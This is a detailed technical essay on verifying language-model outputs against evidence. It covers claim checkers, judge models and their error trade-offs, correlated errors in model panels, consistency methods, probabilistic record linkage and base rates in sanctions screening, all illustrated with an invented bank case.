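Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced MiniCheck, the best-known small checker, in 2024. They trained it on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. In one method, GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences together supported a claim, and the researchers then removed one. The document still looked relevant but no longer supported the claim. According to Hobbs and Hinson, MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on synthetic data could match GPT-4 at checking whether a document supports a claim.

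Bespoke Labs later trained a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on examples generated by Llama-3.1-405B. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) groups it with HHEM, which Vectara uses to measure hallucination rates, because both models estimate the probability that one text supports another.

The original argument for small checkers was mainly their lower cost. An answer may contain many sentences, and each needs at least one call to the checker. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimated that checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it. Running GPT-4 on the whole benchmark could cost $100, while running a small model on the builder's own machines could cost as little as $1.

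#### General models as judges

A general model can act as a judge with only an instruction and no special training. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) told GPT-6 Astra to judge only from the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated or numerically wrong. They had it return one of two labels. Also asking for an explanation can help a reviewer, but it adds cost and more text that may itself be wrong.

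A strict second model can reject many good outputs. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier et al., 2025) describes a system that extracts arguments from public debates about energy projects and uses a second model to check each one against its sources. On 739 test samples, the second model caught 75% of the bad arguments but kept only 45% of the good ones, and only 42% of the arguments it flagged were bad. Chenene and colleagues accepted this because users would see the errors that got through but would never see the good arguments the model had removed.

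A judge should normally not see the first model's reasoning. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help raters distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When raters had accepted wrong answers to school maths problems without seeing an explanation, they rejected 71.7% of them after seeing explanations from an early version of the open model Tulu 3.1. The figure fell to 60.2% when the explanations came from the model after further training on people's preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the explanations for wrong answers more convincing. Their raters had no source documents, so a checker with the evidence may be harder to mislead, but the bank loses little by giving it only the records and the claim.

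#### Decision models

In 2026, several companies released decision models, which answer a typed question by choosing from a fixed list instead of writing text. These models include TypeSafe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1 and Bespoke Labs' Nimble. For the invented bank, the question could be "Does the notice support this claim?", with the permitted answers "supported" and "not supported". Jev might return "not supported" with a probability of 0.93.

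Do Rosario and Atef calculated that checking a thousand claims costs about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra, a 187-fold difference. If each of the bank's 20,000 drafts contained four claims of similar length, Jev would cost about $4 a year and Astra about $714. Both amounts are so small compared with the harm from one wrongly frozen account that the bank should choose between the models by the errors each makes.

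The probabilities also need testing. Of the claims that Jev gave about a 5% chance of being supported, human annotators had marked 29% as supported. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with a general model, GPT-6 Sol, on 9,852 examples of five types of hallucination. All five decision models were overconfident on average. GPT-6 Sol, which had to estimate its own probabilities, reported confidence of 90% or more in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. A builder who sent a person only the answers with confidence below 90% would therefore miss most of GPT-6 Sol's errors.

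### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

Most of these checkers have scores on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which expert annotators labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. The leaderboard reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%, however few of the claims were unsupported. Each checker's overall score is the average of its scores on the 11 datasets, so each dataset counts equally regardless of size.

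In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported a balanced accuracy of 79.51% for GauntletScore on all 29,320 test claims. The best published average on the leaderboard was 79.45%, from Nimble-v4-max, followed by Clef at 79.0%, Decider and Jev at 78.7%, and d1-ultra at 78.5%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they fixed its rules before the test and released its predictions so that others can check the score. They don't claim a meaningful lead. Their 95% confidence interval, 78.47% to 80.53%, includes all five competitors' scores, with d1-ultra's near the lower end.

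Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 77.4% on the same benchmark, so the best average has risen by only about two points since then. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

The average combines very different results. GauntletScore scored 90.63% on REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps, but only 59.98% on ExpertQA, where the leading systems all scored about 60%. The leaderboard doesn't show which set a sanctions note resembles more. Document length is a partial guide, because GauntletScore's lead over two of its component models was less than one point on documents under 200 words and about three points on documents of 800 words or more.

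#### What an average hides

GauntletScore combines answers from three models, which Hobbs and Hinson call Readers A, B and C. A and B are commercial decision models, and C is a general-purpose model. On the full test, A and B each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson also ran C on a sample of 2,992 claims, and the table gives the results for that sample. The last two columns apply these rates to a hypothetical batch of 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are unsupported.

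| System | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.00% | 225 | 1,575 |
| Reader A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.67% | 322 | 945 |
| Reader B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.81% | 334 | 990 |
| Reader C alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.63% | 205 | 1,827 |

Readers A and C differ by one point in balanced accuracy, but in the invented batch Reader A would pass 117 more unsupported claims and Reader C would flag 882 more sound ones. A bank that is more concerned about wrongly frozen accounts than about extra work for analysts would prefer Reader C. A newsroom checking routine summaries might prefer Reader A.

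The difference can be even larger. Liu and colleagues found three models with balanced accuracy within 0.2 points of each other, at about 82.6%, in detecting claims that conflict with a source or lack support in it. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the bad responses but wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the good ones. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%, while Jev missed 20.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. A builder who chose between these models by balanced accuracy could pick one that misses five times as many bad responses as another.

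Do Rosario and Atef found the same pattern on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev scored 73.27% and GPT-6 Astra 73.83%, a difference well within the margin of error. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, a statistically significant difference. Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that builds this kind of system, but the result favours Astra, the more expensive model, and they released their predictions.

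A checker that returns a probability lets the builder reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims, but it gave a verdict on only 35.2% of all claims. The bank would have to find another way to handle the rest. It could also set a stricter threshold for claims about identity than for claims about addresses.

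When one failed claim blocks a whole draft, each additional claim raises the chance that a false alarm will block a sound draft. Suppose a checker accepts each supported claim with a probability of 89%. If its errors were independent, a draft with five claims, all supported, would pass only about 56% of the time (0.89⁵). The true figure may be higher because checkers probably make related errors within one draft, but a builder can't assume that 89% of sound drafts will pass.

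### Two checkers on the same output

Reddit Answers is a search feature that writes answers from users' posts and comments. Goyal and colleagues split its answers into 2,000 atomic claims and had Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4o-mini each check whether the claims had support. Each claim had three sets of evidence: the comments quoted in the answer, other comments that Reddit Answers listed as sources, and the eight most similar comments that were in the retrieved threads but not in the answer. A claim counted as unsupported if none of the three sets supported it.

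MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. To measure agreement, Goyal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two checkers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at its usual rate, independently of the other. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. From the flag rates above, the two checkers agreed on 77.6% of the claims overall. But they would agree on about 66.5% by chance, because both accept most claims, so kappa is only about 0.33. Goyal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for the comments quoted in the answer and 0.09 for the comments that the answer didn't show.

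A builder who used only MiniCheck would report that more than a quarter of the claims lacked support, while one who used only GPT-4o-mini would report about one in nine. Goyal and colleagues treat neither rate as the true one. The true rate could even be lower than the 8.7% that both checkers flagged, because both may wrongly flag the same claims. They may also both miss the same unsupported claims.

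GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and two current checkers might agree more. But Jev and GPT-6 Astra still disagreed on 15.2% of claims in Do Rosario and Atef's test. Support is also harder to judge for Reddit Answers because it paraphrases heavily and combines several comments into one sentence.

The bank can find out which checker to trust by having people label a few hundred claims from its own drafts and comparing each checker's results with those labels. It should also use the same checker throughout when it measures progress. Switching from MiniCheck to GPT-4o-mini would cut the reported rate of unsupported claims on Reddit by more than half, even though the answers were the same. Comparisons made with one checker can still be informative. Finance had the highest rate of unsupported claims under both methods, at 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini.

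### Panels and second opinions

A panel combines checkers in the hope that one will catch errors that another misses. The simplest way to combine their judgments is a majority vote. When Liu and colleagues had the three best decision models vote on whether responses agreed with their sources, the panel did worse than its best member alone. A majority vote gives every model the same weight, so two weaker models can overrule the strongest one.

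Another approach is to use a second model only when the main checker is uncertain. For the same task, Liu and colleagues used Perplexity's model first and passed the responses it was least confident about to the next-best model. This raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, 1.9 points above GPT-6 Sol, at a small fraction of the cost. They chose how many responses to pass on using the same data they used to report the result, but using separate data for each step lowered the scores by at most about half a point.

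Do Rosario and Atef got a less encouraging result from a similar arrangement with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. The combination cost a third as much as Astra alone and had nearly the same balanced accuracy. But passing the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence had added little. The combination also accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone. If the bank cares most about false confirmations, sending every claim to Astra would have been better.

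GauntletScore uses agreement more cautiously. Readers A and B read every claim, and the system skips Reader C only when both find the claim supported with high confidence. In the test, the system settled 5,911 claims this way and was right on 98.7% of them. The other 74 were unsupported claims that two models from different companies had accepted with high confidence. The system also counts a contradiction only when two readers agree, so it wrongly flags fewer supported claims than Reader C but catches fewer unsupported ones.

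Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks because they tend to make the same mistakes. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, when independent errors would have produced about 22. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this with a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have made this happen less than once. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that a panel of ten judges was worth 3.51 independent ones. Those judges compared pairs of responses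 to decide which was better, so the figure may differ for support checking.

A builder therefore can't estimate a system's leak rate by multiplying the checkers' miss rates. Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another similar model. *JuryProbe* (2026) found that judge models given no reference documents can agree because they all miss the same false claims, and it uses this risk to decide when to check a panel's verdict against evidence. For the bank, comparing two passport numbers in code is probably more useful than asking a fourth model whether they match.

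### Asking the same model several times

The methods that treat conflicting answers as a warning need no evidence. They put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words. The model should repeat a fact it has learned, but its answers may vary when it is guessing.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced one of the best-known versions, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. The program generates an answer and then several more from the same prompt. In one variant, a model compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the other answers. It gives the sentence a 0 if the other answer supports it and a 1 if it doesn't. The average is the sentence's hallucination score. If 4 out of 20 other answers support a sentence, its score is 16/20, or 0.8.

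Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. The program puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, so "Ana" and "Her first name is Ana" count as one answer. It then calculates

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is zero. It rises as the answers spread more evenly over more groups.

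Suppose the bank gives its assistant only the invented list entry and asks ten times what "A." stands for. The assistant answers "Ana" five times, "Alice" three times and "Alberto" twice. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

This is close to the maximum for three groups, ln 3 or about 1.10, and correctly indicates that the assistant is guessing. If the bank also puts Ana Costa's customer record in the prompt, the assistant copies the name from the record and answers "Ana" all ten times, so H is zero. The list entry still gives only an initial, so the assistant is still guessing, but H no longer indicates it. SelfCheckGPT would fail in the same way, because all the alternative answers would support the sentence.

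Both patterns appear in Kalai and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-V3. The model gave three different dates for one person's birthday, which makes H about 1.10 and would probably trigger a warning. It also gave ten wrong counts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but all were 2 or 3, so H could be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. A threshold of 0.8 would flag the birthday but miss the wrong count.

More recent work also suggests that repeated answers help with some tasks more than others. Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to rewrite explanations so that raters could spot wrong answers more easily. For maths problems, comparing a solution with others from the same model exposed inconsistencies that pointed to errors. For factual questions, adding results from outside fact-checking worked, because the model couldn't supply that information itself. Whether A. Costa is Ana is also a factual question that needs outside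 information.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and excluded systematic errors. A sanctions prompt with a leading question can easily produce systematic errors. The bank can therefore stop a draft because the answers disagree, but it should never release one because they agree. The bank can remove one cause of false agreement by having the assistant extract the details of the list entry in a separate prompt, before it sees the customer's record.

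## Checking a claim that two records describe the same person

In the invented bank case, the match can be false even when every fact in the draft about Ana Costa passes both a field comparison and a support checker, because many people can share a surname and a birth year.

Two records can agree on several details and still describe different people. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Their entries have the same name, country and sanctions programme, but different national identity numbers, fathers and addresses. A rule-based matching program still gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1. Without those three differing details, even a careful analyst could not have used the entries to tell the men apart. Such gaps are normal, as the median record in the study has only five fields filled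 in.

### Weighing the agreement of each field

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard statistical method for this problem in 1969. The UK's Ministry of Justice uses it in Splink, a free program for linking records. The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make typing errors. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. The weight of an agreement is

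w = log₂(m/u)

so each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. Adding the weights to a starting value gives the total:

M = log₂(λ/(1 − λ)) + Σ log₂(mᵢ/uᵢ)

Here λ is the share of all pairs that match, which serves as the probability of a match before the fields are compared. The total, M, gives a match probability of 2^M/(1 + 2^M).

The Australian Bureau of Statistics notes that the size of an agreement weight depends mainly on u, the probability that records of two different people agree on a field. For people whose ages span about 30 years, there are roughly 10,000 possible dates of birth, so two strangers share one about 0.01% of the time. They have the same sex about half the time. Agreement on a full date of birth is therefore strong evidence that two records describe the same person, while agreement on sex is very weak evidence.

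Suppose the invented bank has 400,000 customers, the sanctions list has 10,000 entries, and 200 customers are on it. That makes 4 billion possible pairs, of which one in 20 million is a true match. The starting value is about −24.25. The table adds the evidence about Ana Costa, again with invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Probability if same person | Probability if different people | Ratio | Weight |
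|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname "Costa" agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.89 |
| Birth year agrees | 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 | +5.61 |
| Nationality missing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

The total is −8.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 430. The bank's note lists the first name as missing, but the initial "A." is still some evidence. If the initial agrees for 98% of true matches and 10% of other pairs, it adds 3.29 and raises the probability to about 2%, close to the 2 in 100 assumed earlier for such pairs.

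The missing nationality needs a rule of its own. The Australian Bureau of Statistics extends the method with separate weights for a missing field and for a disagreement:

missing = log₂(m_missing/u_missing)

disagree = log₂((1 − m − m_missing)/(1 − u − u_missing))

In the example, nationality is missing from 40% of true matches and 40% of other pairs, so its absence is not evidence for or against a match. If it were missing from only 30% of true matches, its absence would have a weight of −0.42, which is slight evidence against a match. Nationalities that are present but different are much stronger evidence against one. With m = 0.57 and u = 0.06, the weight is log₂(0.03/0.54), or −4.17, which divides the odds of a match by 18. A model that writes "nationality: no conflict" about a blank field wrongly implies that the nationalities were compared.

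### Common and rare names

A rare surname changes the result because fewer strangers share it. The next table uses the same invented figures except for the number of the bank's customers who have the surname.

| Customers with the surname | Surname weight | Probability from surname and birth year | Probability with the initial added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +6.57 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | +9.89 | 0.2% | 2% |
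| 1 in 100,000 | +16.54 | 19% | 70% |

All three drafts would read "the surname and birth year agree", which would be accurate in each case. The bank should therefore have code add the name's frequency to the note, for example "about 400 customers have this surname". A language model may be able to estimate roughly which names are common, but not how common they are among this bank's customers.

Even the rare name leaves a 30% chance that the customer is someone else. A full date of birth would help more. If Ana Costa's full date matched the entry, and only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers shared a birth date, the probability would rise from 2% to about 82%. That makes the date worth asking for, but 82% is still too low to write "confirmed". Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023) works through a pair that ends at 94% and describes the result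 as uncertain, since most pairs end very close to 0 or 1.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, meaning that two different people who agree on one field are no more likely to agree on another. Names and nationalities are not independent. Suppose 6% of random pairs of people share a nationality, but half of pairs with the surname Costa do. Agreement on nationality would normally add 3.25, but after the surname has been counted, it should add only about 0.2.

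The starting value can cause a much larger error if it describes a different set of pairs from the values of u. The bank's software selects 20,000 pairs a year because they resemble each other, and 200 of them, or 1%, are true matches. A builder who starts from 1% and adds the weights for surname and birth year from the first table would get a probability of 99.8% that Ana Costa is the listed person. This counts the resemblance twice, because the 1% already reflects it. Among pairs selected for their similar surnames, strangers usually agree on the surname, so u is close to m and the agreement adds almost no evidence of a match.

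A language model can make a looser version of this mistake by citing similar names as evidence for a match when a search selected the pair for that similarity. A prompt can tell the model how the software chose the pair, but this isn't necessary when code calculates the weights.

### When true matches are rare

The share of true matches also determines how far the bank can trust a matcher's positive answers. In the invented year, 200 of the 20,000 comparisons are true matches. Suppose a matcher finds 95% of them and wrongly matches 2% of the other 19,800 pairs. It then reports 190 true matches and 396 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct, is 190/586, or 32%. In general,

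PPV = (p × s)/(p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the base rate, s is the share of true matches found and f is the share of non-matches wrongly matched.

| Share of non-matches wrongly matched | True matches reported | False matches reported | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 396 | 32% |
| 0.2% | 190 | 40 | 83% |

The first matcher is right in 98% of comparisons, yet two out of three of its drafts reading "Confirmed match" are wrong. A program that always wrote "No match" would be right 99% of the time but miss every true match. If the matcher detected every true match, its positive predictive value would rise only from 32% to 34%, because nearly all its errors come from the much larger group of non-matches.

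The same matcher would look excellent if a larger share of the comparisons were true matches. Its positive predictive value would be 84% if 10% were true matches, and over 99% if 77% were, which is almost exactly the share in the largest public test of sanctions matching.

### Rules and language models on real sanctions data

OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians and similar records into one database. Its full-time analysts compare pairs of records and decide which describe the same person, company, ship or office. Smith and colleagues turned these decisions into a benchmark of 755,540 pairs from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. In about 285,000 pairs, both records describe people. The pairs are harder to judge than random ones because a search had already removed those that shared no names, numbers or other indexed details.

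They tested OpenSanctions' own rule-based program, RegressionV1, which combines 18 features, such as name similarity and matching identifiers, into a score. They also tested several language models, with and without examples in the prompt. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. The table gives F1 and two error rates calculated from the study's counts, all for tests without examples or automatic prompt tuning.

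| Matcher | F1 | True matches missed | Non-matches wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegressionV1 | 91.3 | 0.5% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8 | 0.7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 7.9% | 3% |

The F1 scores obscure most of the information in the last column. True matches make up 76.9% of the benchmark, so a program that always answered "match" would get an F1 score of 87.0. A third of all pairs are matches by construction. For example, when analysts merge two records of one politician, the database automatically merges the matching records of the offices that politician held. Smith and colleagues note that these pairs raise every system's score.

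If GPT-4o had the same 4% error rate at the invented bank, it would report about 198 true matches and 770 false ones a year. Only about 20% of its reported matches would be correct, compared with about 99% in the benchmark. The error rate might not be exactly the same, since the bank's pairs could be easier or harder, and current models may do better than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. But a score near 99 on this benchmark would not by itself justify letting a model write "Confirmed match".

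The rules and the language models made different mistakes. RegressionV1 matched too readily, as it did with the two Khalid Mehmoods. OpenSanctions had set its threshold at only 0.15 to miss very few true matches, and relied on analysts to remove the false ones. The language models missed true matches when one record used Latin script and the other Cyrillic or Arabic, and when a date or number differed by a small typo. The two approaches are therefore useful together, because a rule-based program can find candidates with little compute and a language model can look for reasons to reject them.

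The study's standard prompt would be dangerous at the bank, though. It contained instructions to look for conflicts and to treat missing fields as normal, along with the rule that "the DEFAULT is POSITIVE unless you find proof of difference". The records for Ana Costa and A. Costa contain no conflict, so a model that followed the prompt would have to answer "positive". That default is reasonable when three pairs in four are true matches, but at the bank 99 pairs in 100 are not matches. The models also had no way to abstain, because the output format allowed only "positive" or "negative". The bank can keep the instruction to look for conflicts and remove the default.

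Some of the public lists may also have been in the models' training data, and the analysts sometimes had to decide from incomplete evidence. In either case, agreement with the analysts' labels doesn't guarantee that a model is right.

#### Two models in opposed roles

Since at least May 2026, OpenSanctions has been experimenting with language models to merge entries in its own database. According to OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), one model acts as an analyst and proposes a decision, and another acts as a senior reviewer and looks for reasons to distrust that decision. If the models disagree, the pair of entries goes to a person.

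In one case, an Austrian record described a deputy municipal councillor in Schlins, and another described a deputy municipal councillor in Schruns. The older scoring method gave the pair 0.97, but these are different villages, and the model rejected the match. In another case, the analyst model proposed merging two Chinese politician records that shared a name, birth month and ethnicity. The reviewer objected that one record listed the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other listed the Gansu delegation, so the pair went to manual review.

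In both cases the models had text about the person's office. The records for Ana Costa contain no such text, so a second model would have no basis for objecting. A bank could give the models its internal notes on customers, but OpenSanctions warns that such notes are sensitive, full of opinion and likely to amplify bias. Public biographies carry a different risk, because the people they describe can have them edited.

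### Two smaller tests and their limits

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared language models with "fuzzy" methods, which score how similar two strings of characters are. The language models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield propose using them only where a fuzzy score is uncertain.

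Allen and Hatfield's test used only the names and addresses of organisations. It left out individuals because sanctions lists contain so many phonetic spellings of their names. Half of the pairs were matches by design, and two identical names always counted as a match. The test could therefore measure whether a model treats "Ltd" and "Limited" as equivalent, but not whether it would wrongly match two different people named A. Costa. The models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 changed the results very little. This would leave a bank with few ways to make the matching stricter.

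The other test comes from Spain's central bank. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025) compared the names of Portuguese companies as banks reported them with the names in official registers. The abstract gives false-positive rates of 20% to 40% for traditional methods and 40% to 80% for chat models, but wrongly calls the chat models' rates "lower". In the results, cosine similarity, which compares two names as lists of numbers, had a rate of 20%. Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one name into the other, had 40%. A third traditional method, Jaccard similarity, had 80%, which is outside the range in the abstract. Among the chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had 40%, and Mistral and Microsoft Copilot had 80%.

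The chat models did no better than Levenshtein distance on the error that the central bank considers unacceptable. The study also has too few non-matches to show that they are worse. Its scores are consistent with a test of 63 cases, only five of them non-matches, so 20% would be one company and 40% would be two. One model, DeBERTa, accepted every case and still reached 92% accuracy. A bank that wants to measure false matches needs hundreds of non-matches, preferably with similar names.

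### Whether a match score is a probability

When a matcher gives a pair of records a score of 0.95, the bank may conclude that 95% of such pairs are true matches. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, tested whether scores can be read this way for RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that outputs a score instead of text. They measured expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped predictions by score, found the gap in each group between the average score and the share of true matches, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

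Across six datasets, the scores were off by an average of about 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, usually because the model was overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a fixed number before converting it into a probability, reduced this error by up to 24%. Dividing by a number above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 without changing which side of 0.5 it is on.

These averages are less reassuring for the bank than they look. RoBERTa gave most pairs a score very near 0 or 1, so the average mostly reflects those pairs and not the uncertain ones in between. In the worst group of one dataset, the score and the true share differed by about 93 percentage points, though such groups held few pairs. A well-calibrated matcher can also be useless. A program that gave every pair at the invented bank a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the pairs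 are true matches, but it couldn't tell any customer from another. The datasets also covered products, citations, songs and companies, not people.

A chat model usually gives the bank no score to check. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that matchers that generate text typically return a decision in words. A larger model doesn't reliably make better decisions. In the paper's 1,215 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, larger models tended to rely more on shortcuts in the training data, and could match less precisely when new data differed from it.

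### How a candidate becomes "the match"

Someone who passes on a result may leave out its score, even if the score is well calibrated. The best-documented examples come from police use of face recognition. The software compares a photograph with a database and returns a ranked list of similar faces. Police rules often describe such a result as an investigative lead, which officers must support with other evidence before arresting anyone.

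In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home and held him for about 30 hours for a crime he had not committed. A facial recognition search had linked his driving licence photo to a still from a video of a watch theft. The Michigan State Police had warned in the file that the match was "not a positive identification" and was no basis for an arrest. Detectives then put his photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him even though she had seen only the video of the theft.

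The lineup repeated the first comparison, so it was not independent evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor selected him for the same reason. A builder who counts Ana Costa's surname twice makes the same mistake. In 2023, Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face recognition search and a lineup. The city's 2024 settlement with Williams bars arrests based only on a face recognition result or on a lineup that follows directly from one.

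The wording of a match can also overstate its certainty. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that one police report had described an uncorroborated face recognition result as a "100% match".

No language model is known to have been involved in any of these cases. The software compared images, and people treated the candidate matches as suspects. The cases are relevant because a language model that summarises search results for an officer or analyst also restates candidate matches, and it can do so thousands of times a year.

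Linking software can turn a probable match into a definite one. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how Splink links people across prison, probation and court systems in the UK. Splink, which is a statistical model rather than a language model, treats every pair of records above a set probability as the same person and gives them a shared identifier. A threshold is a sensible way to handle so many records, but anyone who later sees only the identifier can't tell whether the pair barely passed or was nearly certain. If the match is wrong, a language model that reads the linked records may report a conviction accurately from the file but attribute it to the wrong defendant.

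Suppose the invented bank's search returns seven candidates for Ana Costa, with scores of 0.91 for the first and 0.90 for the second. A model could easily summarise this as "91% match with A. Costa". That summary treats a similarity score as a probability and leaves out a second candidate who fits almost equally well. The bank can avoid this by having code write the result: "First of seven candidates, score 0.91. Second candidate, score 0.90. No identity number available." The database should store the same details with any link, so that colleagues who open the file later also see them.

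### When a missed match is worse

A bank could avoid nearly all false matches by requiring a matching passport number, but it would then miss listed people whose passport numbers are not on the list. In sanctions screening, a missed match can be the worse error. Allen and Hatfield note that missed matches can lead to fines and other enforcement action, and that weak screening lets dangerous groups move money more easily. A false match may leave Ana Costa unable to pay her rent until someone corrects it, but a missed match may continue for years because nobody has a reason to reopen a file marked "No match".

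On OpenSanctions Pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly matched a slightly smaller share of the non-matches than GPT-4o did, but it missed 7.9% of the true matches, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. At those rates, the invented bank would miss about 16 listed customers each year with Opus instead of about two with GPT-4o, but it would have roughly 260 fewer false matches. Which model is better depends on how serious each kind of error is, and the bank should set its threshold on the same basis.

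Language models can also miss matches for odd reasons. OpenSanctions has seen models fail to match a defence minister with a record of the same person later serving as prime minister, because the jobs are so different. Manual checking can miss matches too. Before it used language models, OpenSanctions had people check every pair that lacked perfect structured evidence. The quality was good, but the analysts never reached most of the less obvious pairs, which left many people with several separate records.

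Splitting a hospital patient's information across two records can be dangerous. Suppose one record lists a penicillin allergy, and a second, under the patient's married name, does not. A model that reads only the second could write "no known allergies", which would accurately summarize that record but could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that kills her. A false match can also harm patients, for example by giving one person another's blood group. For an allergy warning, showing a doctor a possible match is probably safer than hiding it, provided the software labels it as possible. For a blood transfusion, the hospital would need proof of identity before relying on either record.

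A cautious system can miss matches if it treats uncertainty as a negative answer. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) had two language models match unclear payment descriptions to shops. For each of 2,000 descriptions, the models could select one of about 20 candidates or none. They were wrong in 5 of the 938 cases where both chose the same shop with high confidence, and in 46 of the 695 where both found no match, a rate about 12 times as high.

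In all 46 cases, both models had failed to recognise a shop that was on the list, so removing the confidence requirement would not have helped. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.86 added 40 wrong "no match" labels, because the system converted every selection below the requirement into "no match", including correct ones. This test used shops, but a sanctions program can make the same conversion for people in one line of code. If the bank's matcher returns a low-confidence result for Ana Costa, the result should stay "possible" until someone obtains a detail that shows whether she is the listed person.

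## Measuring how many false confirmations still get through

Huang, Pei and Wang could count wrong "no match" labels because they knew which shop, if any, each payment description belonged to. A bank that wants to count the errors in its own drafts also needs cases with known answers. It can run these cases through the whole system, from the prompt to the last check, and count the unsupported claims in the final output.

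### Building the test set

Suppose the invented bank draws 1,000 test cases from its old comparisons, in four groups. The first contains near-matches, which are complete records of two different people with similar details, such as the same name and birth year but different passport numbers. The second contains cases with missing fields, like Ana Costa's, where the right draft is an abstention. The third contains requests that presuppose a match, such as those asking the model to "please confirm" one. The fourth contains true matches, because without them a system that abstained every time would get a perfect score.

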